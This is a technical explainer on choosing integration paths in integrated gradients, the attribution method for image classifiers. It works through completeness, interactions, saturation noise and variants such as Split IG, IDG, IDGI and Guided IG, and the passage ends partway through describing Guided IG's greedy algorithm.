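# Choosing the Integration Path in Integrated Gradients: Guided, Blur and Adversarial Variants

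## What a path is and what choosing one can change

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. If an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for the class "house finch", IG assigns each pixel a positive or negative number for its contribution to that score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, which is still in common use. IG follows a straight line from a reference image, usually an all-black one, to the photograph, and adds up the network's gradients along the way. On photographs the result is often noisy, with sizeable values scattered over the background, and since 2020 researchers have proposed several other paths between the two images. Some of what a new path can do, and much of what it cannot, follows from calculus alone.

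### Attributions, gradients and baselines

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define feature attribution as computing, for one input, a score for each feature that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. The features of a colour photograph are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. A heat map of the scores is called an attribution map or, in many papers, a saliency map. Wang and colleagues point out that the task alone has no unique answer, because there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to divide among them. Researchers narrow the possible answers by requiring the scores to obey certain rules.

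Attribution methods usually start from the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output $F$ changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model these rates are the coefficients, and a coefficient times its feature's value is a good attribution. In a deep network the rates vary from one input to the next, and the rates at the photograph itself can be misleading.

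Sundararajan and colleagues show how a gradient can miss a feature's effect, using a function of a single feature, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a score based on it attributes none of the rise to $x$, even though $x$ is the only feature. The flat stretch beyond 1 is called a saturated region. Image classifiers have saturated regions too. Once the probability of "finch" is close to 1, brightening the bird further can hardly raise it.

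The remedy is to use the gradients along the path to the input as well as at the input itself. The path starts at the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever the features show. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and on which the network's score is near zero. For object recognition, they use the black image. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because someone could make a small, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope that reduces the network's score for "elephant" to zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration.

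### The path integral

A path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ is a continuous route $\gamma(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. Every point on the route is itself a complete image that one can feed to the network. The attribution of feature $i$ along the path is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

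The path integral can be approximated in small steps. Each step multiplies the output's partial derivative with respect to pixel $i$, taken at the current image, by the change in that pixel's value, and adds the product to the pixel's running total. A pixel's total changes only on steps where its value changes and the output is sensitive to it. Any attribution method of this form is a path method.

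IG is the path method for the straight line, $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. With a black baseline, the image at $\alpha = 0.5$ is the photograph at half brightness. Since every pixel moves at its own constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, that factor comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

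Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so programs approximate it with a sum. They divide the line into $m$ equal steps, compute the gradient at each of the $m$ intermediate images, average the gradients and multiply by $x_i - x'_i$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a single step with an all-zero baseline reduces IG to the gradient at the input times the pixel value.

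### The path cannot change the total

Let $g(\alpha) = F(\gamma(\alpha))$ be the network's output at each point of the path. By the chain rule, the rate at which $g$ changes is the sum over all features of the partial derivative times that feature's speed:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} .$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$. Hence

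$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x') .$$

This property is called completeness. If the network's score is 0.02 on the black image and 0.92 on the photograph, the attributions sum to 0.90. The derivation does not depend on the line being straight, so the result holds for every path between the same two images.

A walk over hilly ground works the same way. The height gained between a valley and a summit depends only on those two places. If a walker records the height gained while moving east separately from the height gained while moving north, the two entries depend on the route, but their sum does not. A round trip has a net gain of zero. Similarly, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) observes that the attributions around any closed path sum to zero. In both cases, the individual entries need not be zero.

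The derivation needs the partial derivatives to exist along almost all of the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives an example where they do not. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease where the two features are equal, and the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it. ReLU networks have many such creases, but a path normally crosses a crease at a point rather than running along it.

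Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in output and adding steps if the two don't match. Completeness doesn't help in choosing between paths, because every path satisfies it. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, describe any bend in the path as strictly zero-sum, meaning that any extra credit for some pixels is taken from others. Moving the baseline, by contrast, can change the total.

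### Paths matter only through interactions

For additive models, even the division of credit among features is the same on every path. An additive model is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, $F(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. Then $\partial F/\partial x_i$ depends only on $x_i$, so the path integral for feature $i$ equals $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$ however the other features change along the path. For example, if $F = 3x_1 + x_2^2$, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (3, 1).

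The simplest model for which the path does matter is a product, $F = x_1x_2$, again with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1. The partial derivative with respect to each feature is the other feature's value at that point on the path.

- On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$ throughout. Each attribution is $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$, and the result is (1/2, 1/2).
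- If $x_1$ moves first, it travels from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ is still 0. The derivative for $x_1$ is zero all the way, so $x_1$ gets nothing. Then $x_2$ travels from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ is 1, the derivative is 1 all the way, and the result is (0, 1).
- If $x_2$ moves first, the result is (1, 0).

Curved paths can give intermediate attributions. On the path $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, where $x_2$ lags behind $x_1$ at first and catches up at the end, the attributions are (1/3, 2/3). The feature that moves later receives more of the attribution because the other feature is already closer to its final value by then.

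The same product also shows the error introduced by approximating the integral with a sum over steps. Evaluating the gradient at the end of each of $m$ steps on the straight line gives each feature $(m+1)/2m$. Ten steps therefore give 0.55 each and a total of 1.10, where the true total is 1. The total is 1.05 with 20 steps and 1.01 with 100. The completeness check detects this error, which comes from the numerical approximation rather than the choice of path.

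Unlike the additive model, the product contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. The mixed partial derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ is therefore not zero. Kavak and Wachinger derive a formula for how attributions shift as one path deforms into another, and every term in it contains a mixed partial derivative. With two features, the credit that moves from one to the other equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the area between the old path and the new one. For $x_1x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the triangle between the diagonal and the route that moves $x_1$ first has area 1/2, so 1/2 of a unit of credit moves. A new path therefore makes a large difference only where it is far from the old one or where the interactions are strong. Image classifiers have many interactions, since a bright pixel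 counts as part of an edge or a beak only in combination with its neighbours.

None of this identifies the right way to divide the credit, and intuition suggests one only some of the time. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit and the attribution is (1, 0). The Shapley-Shubik method, an older rule from economics, moves the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, which gives (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

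The 2017 paper argued that the straight line is the canonical path because it is the simplest and preserves symmetry. Preserving symmetry means that two features get equal scores if they play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. The paper presented IG as the only path method with this property. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples, and they prove corrected versions of the claim. One version considers only paths on which no feature reverses direction. Among methods that use such paths, IG is the only one that preserves symmetry and also gives unchanged attributions when a feature's scale or zero point changes. Anyone who accepts those requirements has a reason to prefer the straight line. However, the requirements concern fairness and consistency, and a path that satisfies them can still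 pass through images on which the network behaves erratically.

### Three kinds of path

Kavak and Wachinger write any path as the straight line plus a deviation,

$$\gamma(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)x' + \alpha x + \xi(\alpha),$$

where $\xi$ is zero at both ends. They then sort path methods into three classes according to what the deviation may do.

The first class is the straight line itself, including versions that travel it at uneven speed. A path that creeps through the dark images and then hurries through the bright ones has the same attributions as one that moves steadily, because the slower movement and the longer stay cancel out. (This is true of the exact integral. With a limited number of steps, the places where the steps fall still affect the approximation.)

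In the second class, each coordinate is monotone. Every pixel moves from its baseline value to its final value without reversing, but different pixels can move at different times. A pixel that is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the photograph may stay constant for a while or change at any speed, but it always stays between 0 and 0.8. This class includes the routes that moved $x_1$ or $x_2$ first. It also includes Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, which uses the network's gradients to choose which pixels move next.

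A pixel that already equals its baseline value cannot change along a monotone path, so its attribution is zero. With a black baseline, this applies to every black pixel. If the picture shows a black ski mask and the network recognises the mask by its dark fabric, the black parts of the fabric still get no attribution. Kavak and Wachinger call this baseline blindness. The straight-line path has this problem too, and changing the order in which pixels move cannot fix it. Fixing it requires a different baseline or a non-monotone path.

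The third class consists of unconstrained curves. On these, a pixel can leave its baseline value and come back, so it can get credit even if its value is the same in the baseline and the input. This class includes Blur IG's path, which runs from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph to the sharp original, and paths that generative image models produce.

The product $x_1x_2$ shows how a path can give credit to a feature that has the same value at both ends, and what can go wrong. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), so that $x_2$ and the output are both 0 at each end. The straight line gives attributions of (0, 0). Suppose the path instead raises $x_2$ to 1, moves $x_1$ from 0 to 1, then lowers $x_2$ back to 0. The first leg contributes nothing because $x_1$ is still 0. On the second leg $x_1$ gains 1, and on the third $x_2$ loses 1. The attributions are (1, −1), which satisfy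 completeness just as (0, 0) does. If the path had raised $x_2$ to 5, they would have been (5, −5). So the freedom that lets a dark pixel receive credit also allows large scores that cancel each other out and depend entirely on the size of the detour.

Blur IG also uses a different baseline from ordinary IG, starting from a blurred photograph instead of a black image. Several newer methods likewise change both the baseline and the path. When such a method does better than IG with a black baseline, it is unclear from that comparison alone which change was responsible.

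### The measures that comparisons use

Papers that propose new paths support them with pictures and a few numerical measures. Most of the measures assess either faithfulness, which is how well the attributions match what the network relies on, or localization, which is the extent to which high scores fall inside the object that people have marked. Several measures use the network's softmax output, the probabilities that the softmax function produces from the raw class scores, or logits.

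Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE* (2018). Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the class as it falls. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better. Insertion adds the pixels in the same order to an image that lacks them, and a higher area is better.

The softmax information curve (SIC) comes from *XRAI* (2019) and resembles insertion. The procedure starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels in stages. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes the horizontal axis as the amount of information in the partly restored image, roughly approximated by compressed file size. It describes the vertical axis as the class's softmax value divided by its value on the original image, with the median taken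 over images. A larger area under the curve is better.

The area under the ROC curve against human annotations measures localization. Kapishnikov and colleagues treat the attributions as a classifier's predictions of which pixels belong to the marked object. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen object pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

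Faithfulness correlation tests the size of the scores as well as their order. Kavak and Wachinger's version replaces a random subset of about 5% of the input values with the dataset's average colour, and repeats this 100 times per image. It then computes the correlation between the summed attributions of each subset and the resulting drop in the output. A higher correlation is better.

Class sensitivity is how much the map changes when the class being explained changes, for instance from finch to basketball. Kavak and Wachinger compute the similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a randomly chosen other class, so lower values are better. A value near 1 means the two maps are almost identical, as they would be if the method only traced the edges in the picture.

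## Why the straight line collects noise

Integrated gradients integrates the gradient along the whole line, including any saturated region after the output has risen. In the one-feature ReLU example, this did no harm because the gradient there was zero. With many features, the output can stay flat while individual partial derivatives remain large.

### Large scores that cancel

Suppose two background pixels both brighten by 0.5 over a stretch of the line where the gradient is (5, −5). The first pixel's running total rises by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the second's falls by 2.5. These changes sum to zero, so the output does not change, the stretch is saturated, and completeness still holds. But the attribution map now contains two background scores of magnitude 2.5. If the bird's pixels have a total score of 1, each of these background pixels has a score larger in magnitude than the whole bird's.

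Any gradient splits into a part that points along the path and a part at right angles to it. If the gradient is (6, −4) and the movement is again (0.5, 0.5), the part along the path is (1, 1) and the part at right angles is (5, −5). The part along the path gives each pixel 0.5, which accounts for the output's entire rise of 1. The part at right angles adds 2.5 to one pixel and subtracts 2.5 from the other, so the final scores are 3 and −2. The number of independent directions at right angles to the path grows with the number of features, from none for a single feature to 150,527 for an image of 150,528 values.

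Large opposite scores can be correct. In the additive model $F = 5x_1 - 5x_2$, every path from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) gives the two pixels scores of 2.5 and −2.5, because one raises the output and the other lowers it by the same amount. Such scores are noise only if they reflect the particular path chosen rather than how the network uses the two pixels.

### Curvature

The function $F = 0.01\sin(500(x_1 - x_2))$ of two pixels stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so neither pixel can matter much. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), the two pixels are always equal, so the output is exactly 0 and the gradient is (5, −5) at every point. IG therefore gives attributions of 2.5 and −2.5, which are 250 times the function's largest output. If the path changes $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the attributions are about −0.01 and 0.01.

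The function is a very low ripple with very steep sides, and its gradient changes fast. Where the two pixels differ by 0.0063, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, the gradient has reversed to (−5, 5). This rate of change in the gradient is called curvature. Where curvature is high, the gradient at a point on the line can be a poor guide to the network's behaviour even a short distance away.

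Real classifiers also have gradients that change sharply over short distances. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, yet the attribution map turned into the map of another picture. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They tested 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including IG, on the VGG-16 network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. They searched for these alterations deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how much attributions usually differ between similar images.

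Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a bound for networks that use a smoothed version of ReLU. When the input moves along a surface of constant output, the direction of the gradient can change by at most the largest curvature on the surface times the distance travelled. The plain ReLU has kinks where the curvature is infinite, and smoothing them more lowers the bound. A saturated stretch of the IG line runs close to a surface of constant output, so the bound roughly applies where cancelling scores pile up. The gradient there is nearly at right angles to the path, and it can swing from one set of pixels to another if curvature is high. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the effect of curvature with a gradient that turns drastically along a line of high curvature and only gradually where curvature is low.

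### Errors that add up or average out

IG averages the gradients from many steps, which shrinks random errors by an amount that depends on whether the errors at different steps are related. Suppose a pixel moves a distance $d$ in $m$ equal steps, and its partial derivative at each step contains an error of typical size $s$. If the errors are independent, positive and negative ones partly cancel, and the pixel's score is off by about $sd/\sqrt{m}$. If the error is the same at every step, nothing cancels and the score is off by $sd$. With $s = 5$, $d = 0.5$ and 200 steps, the score is off by about 0.18 when the errors are independent and 2.5 when they are identical. If the error keeps its value for runs of 50 steps, the 200 steps contain only four independent values, and the score is off by about 1.25.

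Taking more steps doesn't reduce an error that persists along the path, because the extra steps fall between the old ones, where the gradient is much the same. The completeness check doesn't reveal the error either, because the error is in the exact integral to which the sum converges.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi et al. (2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They fed 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 to untrained networks and plotted the gradient at each. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, jumping unpredictably from one input to the next. They proved that in plain networks the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. In residual networks, which have shortcut connections around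 their layers, it can fall much more slowly. For a 100-layer residual network with suitable scaling, their formula predicts a correlation of 0.7.

IG handles gradients that jump like white noise more easily than gradients that wander, because the jumps average out along the path while the wandering builds up. The analysis holds only for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to make the gradients less like white noise, so the analysis gives no figure for a trained classifier.

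Kapishnikov and colleagues studied trained classifiers to diagnose the noise that Guided IG is meant to remove. They compared the slope of the output along the line with the norm of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In their example image, the slope was close to zero from $\alpha = 0.3$ to the end, while the norm stayed high, by their account an order of magnitude larger. For the house finch photograph, they also measured how closely the gradients at three points on the line matched the gradients at all the other steps. The gradients tended to correlate, so their unwanted parts did not cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that pixels irrelevant to the output can get sizeable scores simply because of the shape of the network's function near the line.

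The comparison of norm and slope is weaker evidence than it first appears. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. The gradient's norm would therefore be far larger than the slope along almost any path, even where the output is rising and the gradient is informative. The persistence of the gradients is stronger evidence, but the published plots for both come from single images.

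### How much the flat stretch contributes

When IG was new, researchers had good reason to think that the flat stretch would contribute little. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, scaled thirty ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception. For most of the photographs, the output had levelled off by $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits and the activity in the network's intermediate layers also levelled off. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found the same early rise in a later network, Inception V4.

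The 2016 paper examined one photograph of a reflex camera. At full brightness, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas left the prediction intact and slightly raised its probability, from 0.994 to 0.997. At low brightness, the pixels with the largest gradients were on the camera. Gradients were also much larger at low brightness than at high brightness, where they were nearly zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues took the early gradients to be the main drivers of the prediction. If that held generally, most of the integral would come from the early part of the line, and the misleading late gradients would add little.

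Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested this on 2,500 images from the ImageNet validation set and three networks. For each image, they found the first point $\alpha^*$ at which the logit of the labelled class had made 90% of its rise:

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : F(\gamma(\alpha)) > F(x') + 0.9\,(F(x) - F(x'))\}.$$

Miglani and colleagues then computed the IG integral separately before and after that point, using 200 steps for the whole line. The two sets of attributions add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, the attributions from the rising part sum to 90% of the change in the logit, and those from the flat part sum to 10%. To compare the size of the scores regardless of sign, they took the L2 norm of each set.

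| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average split point $\alpha^*$ | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| L2 norm of flat part ÷ rising part | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| The same ratio with the split at 99% of the rise | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity, rising part and flat part | 0.259 | 0.350 | 0.469 |
| Cosine similarity, rising part and full IG | 0.627 | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| Cosine similarity, flat part and full IG | 0.879 | 0.852 | 0.867 |
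| Area between perturbation curves, rising part | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Area between perturbation curves, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Area between perturbation curves, flat part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

On Inception-v3, the flat part accounts for a tenth of the change in the logit but has about two and a half times the norm of the rest. Even when the split is set at 99% of the rise, the part after it, which covers the last 1% of the change, has the larger norm on two of the three networks. On every network, the finished IG map also has a higher cosine similarity to its flat part than to its rising part. Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two attribution maps regardless of their overall size, with 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

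The flat part builds up large scores partly because it is long. On Inception-v3 it covers 0.72 of the line on average, about 2.6 times as much as the rising part, so the two contribute roughly equally per unit of length. In the example that Miglani and colleagues plot, the gradient's norm spikes during the rise and is smaller afterwards, though still well above zero. If that is typical, the smaller gradients could build up such large scores only by pointing in similar directions from step to step. This fits the correlation that Kapishnikov and colleagues observed, although the comparison is rough because it relies on averages over images.

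Size alone doesn't show that the flat part is noise, so Miglani and colleagues removed pixels from each photograph in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest scores and once starting with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means that the ranking better separates pixels that matter to the network's output from those that don't. On Inception-v3 the area was 0.249 for full IG and 0.284 for the rising part alone, an improvement of 14%, and the other two networks improved by 17% and 11%. The rising part's scores were also more stable under small random changes to the image. On Inception-v3, their largest change averaged 53% of their norm, compared with 57% for full IG and 67% for the flat part.

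The flat part's area on the removal test was still well above zero, the value expected from a ranking that carries no information, so its scores contain some signal as well as noise. These results also qualify the standard account of saturation. Sarpong and Commey present integration with enough steps as the mathematical fix, but the integral also includes the large, less reliable scores from the flat part.

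### Logits or softmax outputs

Miglani and colleagues used logits. Using the softmax output instead would shrink the gradients on a flat stretch where the network is almost certain. If $P$ is the softmax probability of the class, and we ignore the effect of the other classes' logits, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $P(1-P)$. This factor is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99.

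This probably explains part of the disagreement with the 2016 paper, which computed gradients of softmax outputs. At the end of the line, the factor is only about 0.006 for the reflex camera, which has a probability of 0.994. For a photograph that the network classifies with a probability of 0.6, the factor is 0.24, close to its maximum, so the flat stretch keeps most of its influence. Miglani and colleagues therefore consider softmax helpful in some cases but not a general solution. They derived this from the formula and did not repeat their measurements with softmax outputs.

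Switching to softmax also changes what the attributions explain. A pixel can raise the probability of "finch" by lowering the "sparrow" logit, even if it leaves the "finch" logit unchanged. The full formula includes such effects, so a softmax map shows how pixels affect one class relative to the others.

### Cutting and reweighting the line

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the influence of the flat stretch without leaving the straight line. The simplest is to split the path at $\alpha^*$, which Miglani and colleagues called Split IG. In practice, this means keeping the rising part and discarding the rest. The attributions then sum to 90% of the change in the logit, so completeness holds approximately.

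Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) replaces the sharp cut with a gradual weighting. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by the slope of the output along the line:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad g(\alpha) = F(\gamma(\alpha)).$$

Where the output is flat, the slope is zero, so the gradient gets no weight, however large it is. Most of the weight may fall on a short stretch of the path, so evenly spaced steps could waste much of the computation. Walker and colleagues first measure the output at evenly spaced points, then place more steps where it rises most. In one example, 50 steps placed this way gave a map as good as one from 600 evenly spaced steps.

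IDG was tested on 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks against IG, Split IG and two methods that change the path, one of them Guided IG. IDG came first on all twelve combinations of network and measure. On ResNet-101, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 0.181 for IG, 0.155 for Guided IG, 0.148 for Split IG and 0.108 for IDG. The insertion scores (higher is better) were 0.498, 0.547, 0.535 and 0.592, in the same order. Split IG beat Guided IG on deletion for all three networks and trailed it slightly on insertion for two of them. On these measures, Split IG, which uses only part of the straight line, did about as well as Guided IG, the best-known method that changes the path. IDG, which reweights the straight line, did better than both. Some of IDG's advantage comes from where it places its steps. In a separate test on ResNet-101, giving ordinary IG the same placement lowered its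 deletion score from 0.167 to 0.146.

The paper states that IDG keeps completeness under suitable assumptions, but its formula implies otherwise. At each point of the line, the features' terms sum to the slope $g'(\alpha)$, so after the weighting they sum to its square. The attributions add up to

$$\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha,$$

which generally differs from $F(x) - F(x')$. In the ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises by 1 and IDG gives the only feature a score of 2. The total grows when the same rise happens more abruptly. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the scores, so they are blind to this. A second problem arises where the output falls along the line. The weight there is negative, and a pixel that pulls the output down receives positive credit. The paper's assumption of an output that never decreases excludes such cases, but real networks need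 not satisfy it.

*Important Direction Gradient Integration* (IDGI; Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) removes the contribution of movement at right angles to the gradient, which to a first approximation leaves the output unchanged. It divides the change in output $D$ over each step among the features in proportion to their squared partial derivatives, so feature $i$ receives $D\,(\partial F/\partial x_i)^2 / \sum_j(\partial F/\partial x_j)^2$. The attributions sum to the full change in output. On a step that leaves the output unchanged, with gradient (5, −5), $D = 0$ and both pixels receive zero.

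Yang and colleagues added this rule, IDGI, to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on eleven networks, and it improved every measure they report. On InceptionV3, it raised IG's insertion score from 0.348 to 0.478. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) retested the rule and found that the gains mostly hold for MobileNetV2 and the ResNet family, but not for every method the rule modifies. It also found IDGI more sensitive to the number of steps.

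IDGI removes real opposing effects along with the noise. Because it squares the derivatives, every feature's score on a step has the same sign as the change in output. With gradient (6, −4) and movement (0.5, 0.5), the second pixel lowers the output by 2, but IDGI gives it a positive score of 0.31. In the additive model $5x_1 - 5x_2$, where the correct scores are 2.5 and −2.5, IDGI gives both features a score of zero.

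Path-Sampled IG, by contrast, gives more weight to gradients nearer the input. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, April 2026) proposes choosing the baseline at random from the straight line and averaging the resulting IG attributions. A gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only for the baselines that lie before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, that is a fraction $\alpha$ of them, so the average equals a single integral with weight $\alpha$. This takes no more computation than ordinary IG. The method is a special case of the scheme in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (Kamalov, Falasi and Thabtah, 2025), which multiplies the gradient at each point of the line by a chosen weight.

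These weights favour the end of the line, which is often the flat part. With the average split point on Inception-v3, the rising part would have a mean weight of 0.14 and the flat part 0.64. The resulting attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output along the line. If a logit climbs evenly from 0 to 10 over the first fifth of the line and then stays at 10, its average is 9, so the attributions sum to 1, while IG's sum to 10.

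Kamalov and colleagues proved that the weighting cuts the variance of the scores to a third if the noise is independent at every point of the line. The typical error falls to 58% of its former size, but the weights also halve a constant signal, so the ratio of signal to noise gets slightly worse. If the noise persists along the line, it falls by half as well and the ratio does not change. The published tests add artificial independent noise to three functions of three variables. They confirm the predicted variance but give no evidence that the method produces better attributions on an image classifier.

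### What a shortened path leaves out

Stopping the integral at $\alpha^*$ gives exactly the same attributions as running ordinary IG on the image at $\alpha^*$. With a black baseline and $\alpha^* = 0.28$, that image is the photograph at 28% of its brightness. Miglani and colleagues used a grey baseline, so their path ends at the photograph with 28% of its contrast. In both cases, Split IG explains the network's score for a faint version of the photograph.

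The network may use different evidence at low and high brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that gradients were largest for strong, distinctive patterns at low brightness and for subtle patterns at high brightness. They speculated that the network makes a first guess from the distinctive features and then refines it. For example, the fine markings that separate two species of finch might matter only near the end of the path.

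The output can stay flat even while the evidence behind it changes completely. Suppose the score is the sum of a term for the bird's outline and a term for its plumage, and each term depends on its own feature, which rises from 0 to 1. The outline term climbs to 1 by $\alpha = 0.3$, then declines to 0 at full brightness. The plumage term stays at 0 until $\alpha = 0.3$, then climbs to 1 as the outline term declines, so the total is flat from 0.3 onwards. Because the model is additive, every complete path gives the outline 0 and the plumage 1. Split IG gives the outline 0.9 and the plumage 0. IDG and IDGI also give the plumage 0, because the output does not change while the plumage term grows.

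It is not known how often real classifiers behave like this. The removal test suggests that such cases don't dominate, because the rising part still does better on all three networks when pixels are removed from the full photograph. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the line, and comparing the Split IG map with the full one when the flat part contributes heavily. Differences between the two maps show which scores come from the flat part, but not whether those scores are noise.

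Cutting and reweighting also leave the gradients on the line unchanged. With a third pixel added, the ripple example becomes $F = x_3 + 0.01\sin(500(x_1 - x_2))$, and all three pixels rise together from 0 to 0.5. The third pixel causes the entire rise in output, but IG gives it only 0.5, while $x_1$ gets 2.5 and $x_2$ gets −2.5. The output rises steadily, so there is no flat stretch to remove, and no cut or reweighting changes the 5 to 1 ratio in size between each spurious score and the third pixel's score. IDGI makes the ratio 25 to 1 because it squares the derivatives. A path that moves $x_1$ before the others reduces the two spurious scores to about 0.01 in size and leaves the third pixel's score at 0.5.

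## Guided integrated gradients

In the ripple example, moving one irrelevant pixel before the other almost eliminates their spurious scores. Guided IG tries to find such an order automatically. It keeps IG's two endpoints but uses the network's gradients to decide when each pixel moves, so two networks generally produce different paths for the same photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues call any method whose path depends on the model an adaptive path method.

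### The noise objective

Kapishnikov and colleagues start from a quantity that a good path should keep small:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}}(\gamma) = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha .$$

This objective is the attribution formula with absolute value signs inside the integral, summed over all pixels, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. If two background pixels each brighten by 0.5 where the gradient is (5, −5), the output stays the same but the objective grows by 5. The lowest possible value is the size of the change in output, $|F(x) - F(x')|$. A path reaches it only if no pixel's movement pushes the output in the opposite direction at any point.

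A high value doesn't always indicate noise. In the additive model $5x_1 - 5x_2$, where the two pixels have opposite effects on the output, every monotone path from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) has a value of 5.

Finding the best path would require knowing the gradient at every image the path might visit, in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Even moving one pixel at a time leaves too many paths to search, since ten pixels alone can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. Guided IG therefore uses a greedy approximation. It computes the gradient only at the current image and moves the pixels that add least to the objective per unit of change.

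### The greedy algorithm

All pixels start at their baseline values, and a pixel is unfinished until it reaches its value in the photograph. The user chooses the number of steps $T$, which was 200 in the published experiments, and the share of pixels to move at once, which was 10%. Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output at the current image.
2. Among the unfinished pixels, select the 10% whose partial derivatives have the smallest absolute values.
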